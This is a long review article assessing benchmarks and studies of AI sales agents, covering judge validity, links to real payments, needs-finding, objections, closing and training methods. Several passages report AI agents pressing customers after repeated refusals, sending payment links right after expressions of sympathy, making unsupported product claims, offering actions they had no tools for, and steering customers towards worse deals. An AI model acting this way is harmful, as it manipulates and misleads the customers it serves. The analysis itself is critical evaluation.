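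To check the combined score, Su and colleagues had eight raters mark 2,000 conversations on the same scale from 0 to 10. The raters had experience in sales or sales operations and did not know which model was selling, how difficult the customer was or what the automatic score had been. At least two of them marked each conversation. The automatic scores correlated with theirs at 0.86. For the four parts of selling performance, the correlations were 0.86 for commitment, 0.82 for objections, 0.80 for information and 0.79 for next steps. (The published judge instructions ask for a single number, so the automatic marks for the parts must come from a separate version.)

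That is about as close as the raters were to one another, with pairs of raters correlating at 0.82 on average. The correlations also ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 within the five difficulty tiers, so the agreement isn't just a result of everyone giving high marks with easy customers and low marks with hard ones. Agreement varied between sales models, from 0.75 for Doubao-1.5-pro's conversations to 0.91 for GPT-4o's, so a comparison involving Doubao is less certain than the overall figure suggests.

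An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 on 100 conversations, and *SmartSalesBench* still cites that figure. The same version gave a rank correlation of 1.0, which would mean the raters and the software put all 100 conversations in the same order. Such a match is very unlikely when the raters agree with each other at 0.82. The newer figure comes from twenty times as many conversations and is much more believable.

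All eight raters worked for the company that built the benchmark. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) provides a second check, though Tannenbaum founded a company that sells sales agents. Three trained raters rescored 500 English conversations without knowing who the seller was, and their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.82. Tannenbaum also had 24 human salespeople sell to CustomerLM. Those with one to three years of experience scored 6.13, and those with at least five years scored 6.88. If experience makes people better at selling, the score measures some of that skill.

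These checks show that the software applies the marking scheme much as trained people do, but not that the scheme rewards what makes customers buy. Su and colleagues used the raters' marks to justify weighting intent and selling performance equally. Across four models, the correlation with raters averaged 0.86 with equal weights, 0.80 when intent counted for 30 per cent and 0.73 when it counted for 70 per cent. That is a good reason for equal weights if the aim is to reproduce a sales employee's opinion of a transcript, but a seller who wants to know which agent will bring in more orders needs to compare the scores with orders.

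### Whether higher scores go with real sales

A score can agree with human raters without predicting sales. The quality score in SmartSalesBench uses the weights that best matched human judgments, with a correlation of 0.81, yet conversations in which the simulated customer bought scored lower on average than the others. In Tannenbaum's live trial, the agent with the higher SalesLLM score sold more, but the trial compared only two agents.

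Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested whether quality scores for sales conversations were associated with actual payments. Their data come from a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents pay from 469 yuan for a month to 1,688 yuan for a year. They selected 60 conversations between parents and human salespeople, 25 that led to a verified payment and 35 that did not. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows how strongly each score was associated with payment.

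| Quality | Weight in the total | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to advance and when to pause) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Total with these weights | | 0.272 |
| Total with equal weights | | 0.230 |

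Only pacing and finding needs remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities at once, and their correlations are modest. If you picked one conversation that ended in payment and one that did not, the first would have the better mark for finding needs roughly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The association between pacing and payment became slightly stronger when Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of messages, so it does not appear to arise only because long conversations produce both more sales and different marks. A pacing mark one point higher went with about three times the odds of payment, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 7 times.

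The correlation for handling objections, 0.143, is based on 57 conversations, because the parent raised no objection in the other three. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with so few conversations the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 0.4. Handling objections might matter as much as finding needs, or not at all. The near-zero result for memory is similarly uncertain.

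Chen and colleagues argue that a total score predicts sales less well than its best part because it mixes useful qualities with useless ones. (They call the 0.272 total "equal-weighted", but it uses the unequal weights in the table. Equal weights give 0.230.) The argument is plausible, but they did not test whether the gap between 0.368 and 0.272 could be due to chance, and in a sample of this size it easily could be.

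Chen and colleagues also tried giving pacing 40 per cent of the weight and memory none, which raised the total score's correlation to 0.351, still below the correlation for finding needs alone. The new weights came from a pilot of 14 conversations with only three sales, but the researchers then used the same 60 conversations to study the individual qualities and to compare six sets of weights. In a stricter check, they fitted weights to 45 of the conversations and tested them on the other 15, rotating the groups over four rounds. The fitted weights beat equal ones in three rounds, and their average correlation was 0.294, against 0.179 for equal weights. The results varied so much between rounds that this is weak evidence for the fitted weights.

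The choice of conversations matters more than the weights. On the platform, 319 of 59,316 conversations led to a payment, or about one in 186, compared with 25 of 60 in the sample. Including more sales makes the two groups easier to compare but also increases the correlations. At the platform's rate, the same difference in marks for finding needs would give a correlation of only about 0.05. The 25 successful conversations also came from a pool of 170 "golden" ones, not all 319. If conversations were chosen for that pool partly because they were good examples of selling, their high marks would be expected.

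The parents' interest could also have raised the salesperson's marks, rather than the other way around. The judge read whole conversations, including the parents' replies. A parent who already wants the service answers questions readily and rarely pushes back, which makes the salesperson look attentive and well paced. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation to see whether the marks predict what happens later. SalesLLM's judge, which credits only the customer's responses, would have the same problem with real customers. The problem matters less in the benchmark because every agent faces the same set of scripted customers.

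The matchmaking study gives SalesLLM some support for rewarding agents that gather information. It provides little evidence about objections, and it includes only human salespeople, so the pattern could differ for AI agents.

### When the agent asks for the order too often

Chen and colleagues separately analysed 100 conversations held by the platform's AI sales agent. The agent reached the closing stage in 72 per cent of them, but they report that it never met their threshold for trust. They conclude that it follows the steps of a sale without earning the parent's confidence.

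The two figures come from different samples. The 72 per cent is from all 100 conversations, sorted by a program that was right about 80 per cent of the time in a check of five conversations. The zero is from ten conversations, which a language model placed on a ladder of trust without any human check. One of the ten reached the second-highest step and three reached the step below it. The top step requires the parent to discuss the price with the intention of buying, and Chen and colleagues used it in the pilot as a stand-in for a sale. The result is therefore nearly the same as finding no sales in ten conversations. At the rate of one sale in 186 conversations, human salespeople would usually make none in ten ordinary conversations either.

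The ten conversations themselves are better evidence. In six of them, the agent carried on after the parent had turned it down at least three times. In seven, it expressed sympathy and immediately sent a payment link. In the larger sample, the agent spent an average of 25 messages on closing, compared with 4.5 for human salespeople in 30 successful conversations. Part of this difference comes from the choice of examples, since successful conversations need less closing, but an agent that ignores three refusals still has a problem with pacing.

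Scoring replies one at a time can miss faults that appear only over a whole conversation. A sympathetic message with a payment link can look fine by itself even if it is the fourth one that day. Chen and colleagues stopped 21 good human conversations at a total of 50 places and compared the AI agent's next reply with the human one. The agent and the human each had the better reply 19 times, and the other 12 comparisons were ties. The agent's replies scored higher for empathy, at 3.86 against 2.88.

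An average over several qualities can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. In the pilot, the AI agent's overall score was slightly higher than the human salespeople's (2.62 versus 2.47) because its excellent memory made up for its poor pacing. Chen and colleagues had picked the human conversations from completed sales and the AI ones for high engagement, so the comparison cannot show who sells better.

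Chen and colleagues limit the total score of an agent that keeps selling after repeated refusals. After three refusals, the agent gets the lowest mark for pacing and its total cannot exceed 2.4 out of 5. After five, the limit is 2.0. The platform also requires each version of the agent to pass a set of safety cases before its quality score counts. In one round, a version that scored 2.99 failed because it did not recognise a soft refusal, and the platform approved another that scored 2.91. Chen and colleagues have not reported whether the approved version sells more.

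Even a score that predicted payment perfectly would not measure what happens after the sale. Half of the "golden" conversations showed a loss of trust after the parent paid, and 43 per cent mentioned a refund. Some buyers were elderly parents who paid on impulse late at night. Fitting the weights to payments alone would make the judge count those conversations as successes.

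## Finding needs, using evidence, answering objections and closing

### Fifteen models and a group of salespeople

The table shows the average SalesLLM scores, out of ten, that Su and colleagues report for fifteen models and a group of human salespeople. The human salespeople sold only in Chinese and only to the GPT-4o customer.

| Seller | GPT-4o customer, Chinese | GPT-4o customer, English | CustomerLM, Chinese | CustomerLM, English |
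|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 6.74 | 5.64 | 6.86 | 5.32 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (V3.1) | 6.74 | 6.10 | 7.03 | 5.80 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 6.52 | 6.39 | 5.93 | 6.03 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 6.50 | 6.31 | 6.89 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.48 | 5.97 | 5.55 | 5.56 |
| Human salespeople | 6.33 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.16 | 5.53 | 6.15 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.06 | 6.13 | 5.70 | 5.63 |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.01 | 5.92 | 7.14 | 5.55 |
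| Gemma-3-27B | 5.90 | 5.97 | 5.66 | 5.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.81 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 5.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.74 | 5.95 | 5.32 | 5.24 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 5.71 | 5.94 | 5.93 | 6.03 |
| Xiaomi-MiMo-V2 | 5.65 | 5.67 | 5.59 | 5.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.40 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.22 | 5.90 | 5.92 | 5.84 |

Five models scored above the salespeople, and the best two reached 6.74, compared with 6.33 for the salespeople. The salespeople worked in finance or consumer goods and had at least a year's experience, which Su and colleagues describe as junior to intermediate. The study had no expert group, so it can only show that good models match ordinary salespeople at selling to GPT-4o by text.

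Experts would probably have done better. In Tannenbaum's English test, where CustomerLM played the customer, the best general-purpose model scored 6.21, about the same as the less experienced salespeople (6.13) and well below the more experienced ones (6.88). Each group had only twelve people, though, and they earned $8 per closed deal on top of hourly pay.

The results with CustomerLM, the trained buyer, don't support Su and colleagues' claim that stronger models score consistently higher. With the GPT-4o customer, the scores of the three Qwen3 models, which differ greatly in size, rise with size in both languages (5.40, 5.81 and 6.48 in Chinese). With CustomerLM in English, they fall slightly as size increases, from 5.79 to 5.62 to 5.56. The highest score in the table, 7.14, belongs to GLM-4-9B, one of the smallest models tested, with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model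 learns in training). It beats the later and much larger GLM-4.6 in three of the four columns. Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but general ability is a poor guide to a model's score with CustomerLM.

All fifteen models are also older than the leading models of late 2026. The newest in the table, the two Gemini 3 models, date from late 2025. Among top-end general-purpose models, Tannenbaum's reruns add only GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. There are newer results for product advice, which is part of a seller's job.

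### What sellers do in live chats

Tannenbaum's live trial on 100 websites compared how well three kinds of seller handled different parts of a sale: Javo, a sales agent fine-tuned on commercial conversations; GPT-5.2 with the same tools and product data; and the websites' own chat staff. A language model labelled the transcripts, and on 600 of them its labels agreed well with those of human coders (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

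| Behaviour, as a share of conversations | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before first recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Customer raised an objection and the seller resolved it | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |
| Median number of messages | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review.

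GPT-5.2 did worse than the human staff on every behaviour, even though a sales trainer had written it rules that covered most of them. The rules were to ask about needs before recommending anything, answer objections with facts from the catalogue, and propose a concrete next step. GPT-5.2 still made a recommendation without asking about needs in 39 per cent of conversations. Shorter conversations may explain part of the gap, since an agent has little chance to do anything else when a visitor leaves after two questions.

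The comparison with human staff is less reliable. Only 20 of the 100 websites had staffed chat, mostly hotels, holiday rentals and furniture shops, so the staff may have had a different mix of customers. Tannenbaum also points out that nobody assigned these behaviours at random. The table therefore shows how the sellers differed, but not which behaviour brought in orders.

### Finding needs

A question is useful if its answer could change the recommendation. In the SalesLLM conversations about marathon shoes, DeepSeek-Chat asks useful questions about mileage and terrain. GPT-4o learns that its runner wants durable, well-cushioned shoes, then asks about brand and colour. When the runner has no preference, GPT-4o offers to describe a list of options, but it never uses the answers or names a shoe. Su and colleagues call this the passive question-and-answer pattern of weaker models.

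DeepSeek's recommendation isn't ideal either. It presents a shoe called the Trail Runner Pro X1 as a perfect match for the runner, who trains mostly on roads. DeepSeek had only this one product to sell, but under SalesLLM's standard instructions, the agent should politely tell the customer when a product fits poorly.

Professional salespeople were better at this in an early comparison. *Salespeople vs SalesBot* (Murakhovs'ka, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 of them with SalesBot, an agent built on the ChatGPT of the time. Both sold complicated products, such as televisions, guitars and coffee makers, to a simulated shopper. Both sellers had a buying guide and a catalogue of about 30 products for each category. The shopper had five preferences but learned each one only when the seller asked a question that matched it, as an inexperienced buyer might.

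The salespeople uncovered 2.8 preferences per conversation, compared with 1.7 for SalesBot. They waited longer before recommending anything (7.9 turns, compared with 6.0), and 54 per cent of their recommendations were right, compared with 44 per cent of SalesBot's. About four products in each catalogue suited a given shopper, so a random pick would have been right about 13 per cent of the time. With 150 SalesBot conversations and at most 225 human ones, the ten-point gap in correct recommendations is just within what chance could produce. The larger gap in preferences uncovered is better evidence that SalesBot recommended too soon.

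Neither result is impressive, partly because of the simulated shopper. A conversation ended when the shopper accepted a product, so the shopper accepted unsuitable products about half the time. In one sample chat, a shopper wants a large television for films and sport. The seller asks about size and use, then recommends a 65-inch LG for $1,800. The shopper also has a budget of around $2,000 and a room with a lot of daylight. The seller asks about neither, and the price fits the budget only by chance.

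More questions would not always help, because buyers often don't know what they want until they learn more about the product. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker shopping for boots. The hiker can answer a question about price or size. But a question about lug depth, the depth of the tread, is useless to someone who has never heard of it. Saracay and colleagues sort product features by what the buyer needs in order to form a preference:

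- For a search feature, such as price, a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, such as a style, the buyer needs to see some examples.
- For a credence feature, such as one fabric over another, the buyer needs an explanation.

They tried this on 25 people choosing a sweater with ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation, but any written preference counted, so some may have been guesses. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

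Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a simulated shopper starts with only a few preferences and gains more when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. After at most five turns, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. None of the five models tested found the right item more than 56 per cent of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked correctly 94.3 per cent of the time when given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to rely on conversation. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which helps only if the customer can answer them.

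The test is strict because it counts only one item in a catalogue of tens of thousands as right, although a real shopper would be happy with any of several sweaters. Few people also have preferences on more than thirty features of one garment. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is still informative, because the scores before and after were measured by the same standard. The model could search the catalogue well but did too little to help the shopper work out what to search for.

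### Choosing from a range of products

The main SalesLLM test gives the agent only one product to sell, so it leaves out an important part of the job, which is choosing what to offer. Su and colleagues therefore gave three of the leading models six products per conversation, and later fifteen. The table shows their scores with CustomerLM, Chinese first and then English.

| Model | One product | Six products | Fifteen products |
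|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 6.89 / 5.48 | 6.16 / 5.93 | 6.47 / 6.11 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.03 / 5.80 | 6.24 / 5.67 | 6.35 / 5.65 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 5.93 / 6.03 | 6.56 / 5.95 | 6.54 / 5.98 |

Scores stayed about the same or rose a little when the agent had fifteen products to sell instead of six, perhaps because it had more chances to find something the customer liked. In Chinese, going from one product to six lowered Doubao's and DeepSeek's scores by more than 0.7 points each and raised Gemini's by more than 0.6. Gemini may be better at choosing a product and the other two at pushing a given one, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

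In Su and colleagues' figures, Doubao overtakes DeepSeek in Chinese and Gemini in English when the number of products rises from six to fifteen, although they say that the order of the three models stays the same. The gaps are small and the fifteen-product test used only 200 scenarios per language, so it is safer to say that it found no reliable order.

Choosing among the six products was also easy, because people had picked them to suit the customer's likely preferences. Choosing among the fifteen was harder, because only one was the target and the other fourteen were competitors from the same catalogue. Su and colleagues report the usual score for this test but not how often the agent recommended the target, so an agent could score well by selling a customer the wrong product.

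### Using evidence

Good evidence answers the customer's question with a fact the seller can support. In a SalesLLM example, the engineer from Luoyang who is saving for retirement asks whether his deposit is guaranteed. The agent replies that deposit insurance covers principal and interest up to 500,000 yuan. This matches the product data and includes the limit, which a careless seller would leave out. The agent also says that he can withdraw part of the money early, but not whether he would lose interest by doing so. The product data doesn't include this information either. Since the customer worries about locking his money away, an honest answer would have mentioned that the effect on interest was unclear.

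In another example, the agent follows a supported claim with an unsupported one. A pet owner asks whether a cordless vacuum cleaner's battery will last for a whole apartment. The agent correctly says it runs for up to 60 minutes and adds, without asking how big the apartment is, that this is typically more than enough for a standard apartment.

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results on this skill. It tests shopping advice from models including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Several of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping company. They selected 169 difficult cases from real shopping requests and gave each model the dated conversation so far, along with product records. In one case, the deadline for a gift has passed, everything must fit into one bag, and the hospital's list and the feeding plan are still unknown. A good reply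 drops the old deadline and doesn't guess what the list or the plan says.

Experts wrote 1,328 criteria for the replies, most of them in two groups. Core criteria cover the minimum, such as following the customer's requirements and not inventing facts. Excellence criteria cover advice that helps the customer decide, such as a clear comparison or a recommendation that depends on something the customer still has to find out. A smaller group covers safety.

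| Model | Core criteria met | Excellence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.9% | 21.1% |

The best models now meet nearly all the basic (Core) requirements, but none of the ten tested met even half of the Excellence criteria. In most Core failures, the model either claimed something about a product that the records did not support, or turned a true feature into a promise that the product would suit this particular customer. The claim about the vacuum cleaner's battery is a mild case of the second.

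It is hard to tell how low 40 per cent is without a score for human sellers. The experts based their criteria on excellent replies from completed orders, but a reply that meets more of the criteria may not sell more. The test also covers only a single reply, so it can't show whether a model would have asked the right question earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both one of the models tested and the judge. A human expert reviewed its labels and disagreed with only 41 of 13,280, which suggests that either the labels were very accurate or the reviewer was lenient.

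People make unsupported claims too. Murakhovs'ka and colleagues used GPT-4 to check each chat against the buying guide and catalogue, and it found a claim that didn't match in about a quarter of chats, whether the seller was SalesBot or a person. One salesperson said that a coffee maker had a hot water dispenser, which the catalogue did not mention. According to the researchers, salespeople mostly made such claims when they were steering a shopper to a more expensive product or answering a question without knowing the answer.

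Longer replies don't necessarily contain more evidence. SalesBot's messages averaged 62.5 words and the salespeople's 35.3. Crowdworkers who used the chats to answer quiz questions about the products scored almost the same with SalesBot's chats (32.9 per cent) as with the salespeople's (31.8 per cent). GPT-5-nano was still too wordy in Tannenbaum's small pilot. When one customer asked not to get another list of pros and cons, the general assistant replied with 200 words and the sales version with 236.

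### Answering objections

An answer to an objection has to address the customer's reason for not buying. In the fitness-tracker conversation with Doubao, the customer's objection is about need. He already owns a watch, exercises without tracking, and sees little use for more data. Doubao answers that the most valuable patterns are the ones he would never notice himself, which is relevant, but it gives no example. It then repeats its offer of a risk-free trial. Free returns would address a worry about risk, which the customer had not raised.

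Doubao follows up by mentioning a discount, satisfied customers and limited stock, but these give him no reason to want a tracker either. After the first two, he calls the messages "a bit pushy". Doubao promises not to pressure him, then brings up the limited stock. He had been politely putting off a decision, but now he firmly refuses.

Following up isn't always a mistake. In the same test, with CustomerLM as the customer, DeepSeek-Chat scored an average of 5.92 in Chinese and 5.82 in English, while Doubao averaged 4.58 and 4.40. Gemini-3-pro scored 6.20 in Chinese but only 4.88 in English. With GPT-4o as the customer, all three models scored between 4.43 and 4.91, so testing with that customer alone would not have shown the difference.

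Gemini and DeepSeek scored higher in the follow-up than in the main test (6.20 against 5.93, and 5.82 against 5.80), although Su and colleagues say that every model scored lower. The higher scores are surprising because only customers who had already declined remained. Either the second approach worked very well on them, or the longer conversations gave the judge more to reward. Knowing what share of these customers finally bought would help to settle this.

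Sellers often offer a price cut when the customer's objection is about something else. In *SmartSalesBench*, the store manager could take up to 5,000 rupees off a phone, more than any other agent, yet he had the lowest success rate with the business owner, at 16.8 per cent. That customer has a budget of 120,000 rupees and is mainly afraid that a new phone will interrupt his work. He is scripted to start softening when he hears about battery life and reliability. The benchmark's exact percentages are doubtful, but the result makes sense because a discount matters little to a customer who can already afford the phone.

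In Tannenbaum's live trial, 60 per cent of Javo's conversations contained an objection that the agent resolved, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 57 per cent for human staff. These are shares of all conversations, including those in which the customer never objected, so they are not success rates. If customers raised objections in 65 per cent of conversations with Javo and 42 per cent of those with GPT-5.2, the two agents would have resolved almost the same proportion, about 93 per cent. Customers may well object less to GPT-5.2, because it makes fewer specific recommendations. We would need to know how many objections customers raised to tell whether Javo answers them better.

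### Closing

A good close proposes a specific step that the seller can carry out, once the customer has a reason to take it. With the marathon runner, DeepSeek-Chat offers to place the order and then provides a payment link, while GPT-4o only offers to describe more shoes.

Tannenbaum argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026) that this reluctance is normal for a general-purpose assistant and probably good for the people who use it. Someone who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy wants help deciding and has no reason to care which shop gets the order. The assistant should compare brands, admit uncertainty and leave the customer free to buy nothing. A shop's agent also has to move a suitable customer towards an order. On this view, a general assistant on a shop's website gives good advice but doesn't ask for the sale.

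To show that assistants behave this way, Tannenbaum searched for certain phrases in conversations held with GPT models between 2023 and 2025. In 279 conversations that opened with something like a request for buying advice, 63 first replies contained a recommendation phrase such as "best option", and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter search for people who clearly wanted to buy something left 56 conversations. In these, 24 first replies contained a recommendation phrase, 32 contained a qualification such as "it depends", and again none proposed a transaction.

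These counts are weak evidence about selling. The models could not add items to a cart or book a demo, so it would have been odd to offer. The search also covered only the first reply, and a good salesperson would rarely ask for the order that early. In the desk-chair example, the agent first asks for the order in turn 10.

Tannenbaum also looked at newer answers from GPT-5.4 to 383 different questions about purchases. Transaction phrases appeared in 9.5 per cent of answers when the question included a word such as "buy" or "book", and in no answers to requests for a recommendation. The model may detect when someone is ready to buy, or it may repeat words from the question. The questions came from projects that track how often AI systems mention particular brands, so they may not resemble what shoppers ask.

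Tannenbaum's company sells the specialised agent that the argument recommends to shops. Tannenbaum discloses this and says that the phrase counts don't measure sales or show what caused the models' behaviour. The live trial supports the argument better than the phrase counts do. GPT-5.2 had a shopping cart, a booking tool and an instruction to propose a next step, but it didn't propose one in 32 per cent of conversations. Not all general-purpose models are slow to ask for the sale, though, since DeepSeek-Chat asked the runner for the order in its second message.

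Instructions can make a model close more often without improving how it closes. In Tannenbaum's pilot, a customer looking for an office says that the company may outgrow the space after six months. One office has a six-month contract, and the other has a lower monthly price but a 24-month contract. As a general assistant, GPT-5-nano explains the trade-off without clearly choosing either office. As a sales representative, it recommends the 24-month contract and offers to lock it in. A scoring scheme that rewards a concrete next step would rate the second answer higher, although the first does the customer less harm.

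The model also had no way to finalize an order or booking. In four of the five scenarios, the sales version offered to do something it had no tool for, such as shipping a cable or holding a venue. The general assistant did so in two. A shop can prevent some of this by connecting the agent to its order system and telling it exactly which actions it can take.

Chen found that simulated customers stay interested after a pitch more often than real ones do, which makes it harder to test when an agent should ask for the sale. An agent that learned to close sales with simulated customers may therefore ask too early and too often.

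Sometimes the agent should not try to close the sale. In another of Tannenbaum's scenarios, a therapist needs a soundproof room for confidential sessions, and the only product is a shared desk with access to meeting rooms. The sales version of GPT-5-nano responds that the desk doesn't meet this need, but still discusses signing the therapist up for it as a stopgap until a private office is available.

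## Training a model to sell

Models don't always follow written instructions on how to sell. In Tannenbaum's live trial, GPT-5.2 often recommended something before asking about needs, although it had been instructed to ask first. Developers who want more than instructions can achieve train the model on recordings of people selling, conversations with simulated customers, or both.

### What a recorded sale can teach

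To train a model on sales results, a developer needs each recording labelled with whether the customer bought. These labels usually have to come from the seller's order system, and many recordings lack them. Javo's training data contains 4.6 million conversations, but Tannenbaum could match only 17.4 per cent of them, about 800,000, to an outcome.

The label also applies to the whole conversation rather than to individual messages. When the customer in the desk-chair example places her order, the record doesn't show whether the height specification, the free returns or the cheaper alternative persuaded her, or whether she would have bought the chair anyway. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps led to an outcome.

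The outcome of a telesales call seems to be largely settled early. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, 2025) studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecoms company offered its mobile customers an electricity contract. Of these, 5.5 per cent ended in a sale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict the result from the first 60 seconds of the transcript. Given one new call that ended in a sale and one that did not, the model rated the successful call higher 94 per cent of the time. None of the roughly 1,460 test calls it rated least promising (60 per cent of the test set) ended in a sale.

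Successful calls lasted ten and a half minutes on average, so most of the selling came after that first minute. The customer's situation probably explains much of the result, since some people have no say over the household's electricity and others already have a good contract. But the first minute also includes the salesperson's opening, and the model may have detected some of the salesperson's skill. Success rates ranged from 0 to 16.9 per cent between salespeople, even though the company assigned customers to them at random.

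An agent can still learn from recordings when to give up on a call. If a salesperson had hung up on a failed call after 60 seconds, the company would have saved the remaining time and lost no sale. Manzoor and colleagues therefore worked out the best moment to quit each recorded call and trained GPT-4.1 to imitate those decisions. The model could quit after 60 or 90 seconds. It cut the total time on test calls by 36 per cent and lost two or four of 132 sales (the paper gives both numbers). The same method doesn't work for choosing what to say, because no recording shows how the customer would have responded to something else.

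### Copying good salespeople into a prompt

Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues at the software company Amity (2025), in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, used recordings mainly to write better instructions. They copied how good salespeople behave on the phone, not how their voices sound. They sampled about 1,000 calls and separated the top sellers from the average ones. They wrote a job description from about 40 good calls and took product facts, common objections and ways to close from further calls on each topic. They combined this material into a written playbook for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that takes in and produces speech directly.

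Choosing calls by seller instead of by outcome helps with credit assignment, because someone who sells more over hundreds of calls is probably doing something right. But this comparison needs hundreds of calls per seller. The salespeople in the electricity campaign averaged 147 calls each. At the overall success rate, that would give about eight sales, and luck alone could easily make it four or twelve.

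The team had human agents and the AI call the same three scripted customers, and seven evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which calls the AI had made. The AI did about as well as the humans at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at answering objections and moving towards a sale. This was partly because the playbook didn't make clear that the goal was to book an appointment, its emphasis on politeness made the AI back down too often, and the AI sometimes read list markers aloud ("Point number two").

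After the team rewrote the playbook and fine-tuned the model on 50 product questions and a dozen well-handled objections, its scores for handling objections and for sales drive rose by roughly 20 per cent. The test covered only three scenarios, and because the team changed the playbook and the model together, it is unclear which change helped.

### AI-Salesman and its training data

In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their agent phones restaurant owners and other merchants to sell them advertising promotions.

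The team also released TeleSalesCorpus, which they call the first dataset in this field grounded in real sales conversations. The grounding is indirect, because GPT-4 wrote all 2,000 dialogues. The team first labelled real calls by stage, from the opening through the promotion to a polite goodbye, and stored each exchange under its stage. One copy of GPT-4 then played the merchant and another played the salesperson. A third decided which stage the conversation had reached and looked up a similar real exchange for the salesperson to imitate. The team generated 2,500 dialogues this way and removed those too short, repetitive or off-topic.

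In one example, the merchant owns a new Italian restaurant and worries about nearby competitors. The salesperson may offer a bonus coupon worth 10 for a payment of 50, but only on the terms listed in its instructions. GPT-4 generates the merchant's objections, so TeleSalesCorpus has the same weaknesses as other data from simulated customers. The team also has more than 8,000 real calls, which remain private.

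### Learning from noisy dialogues

Salespeople on real calls ramble, make mistakes and say things that don't help, so fine-tuning on those calls teaches a model to imitate the bad replies along with the good ones. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to avoid this. At each point in a dialogue, the model makes several attempts, each with private reasoning followed by a reply, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

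Most of the novelty is in how they score the reasoning:

score = log P(reasoning) + log P(reference reply | reasoning)

The reference reply is what the salesperson said at that point in the dialogue. The first term is higher when the model assigns the reasoning a higher probability. The second is higher when the reasoning makes the reference reply easier to predict. Suppose a merchant says that business has been slow since the opening, and the salesperson asks whether he has looked at his customer traffic. Reasoning such as "new shop, so find out about traffic first" makes that question more likely, so it scores higher on the second term than reasoning about discounts. Three other rewards cover format, length and how close the model's reply is in meaning to the reference reply.

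Zhang and colleagues hope that this teaches sound strategy, because a poor reply should be hard to justify. But the method only compares attempts made at the same point in a dialogue, and they all share one reference reply. If that reply is bad, the attempt that predicts it best still gets the highest reward. The reward also does not depend on whether the merchant accepted the offer. The method is a more elaborate way of imitating salespeople, and the model can learn what sells only to the extent that the salespeople in the data already knew it.

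A library of script templates guides the trained model during calls. To build it, the team had GPT-4 extract persuasive passages from past calls with high conversion rates, then grouped similar passages and turned each group into a template. For each turn, a second small model predicts what the sales model should do next, such as answer an objection, following rules about which steps can follow which. The software finds a matching template, fills in the merchant's details and adds it to the sales model's instructions for that turn.

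### How AI-Salesman scored

GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities for each of six sales skills. One of the qualities was factual correctness, meaning that everything the agent said matched the information it was given. AI-Salesman averaged 6.49, compared with 5.46 for the untrained model and 5.69 for a fine-tuned one.

| Skill | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | AI-Salesman |
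|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in role | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 6.50 |
| Analysing the merchant's business | 6.44 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 7.87 |
| Introducing the promotion | 5.28 | 5.32 | 5.41 | 5.98 |
| Declining small talk | 4.35 | 4.68 | 4.72 | 5.52 |
| Handling objections | 3.92 | 4.64 | 4.58 | 4.65 |
| Explaining how to sign up | 6.13 | 6.15 | 6.20 | 7.33 |

AI-Salesman is more accurate than the fine-tuned model at five of the six skills, but the two score nearly the same at handling objections (4.65 and 4.64). Its overall score for objections is still higher, at 6.00 compared with 5.24, because the judge found its answers richer, safer and closer to the guidelines. The lack of improvement in accuracy is worrying because a salesperson has the most to gain from a false claim when a customer objects.

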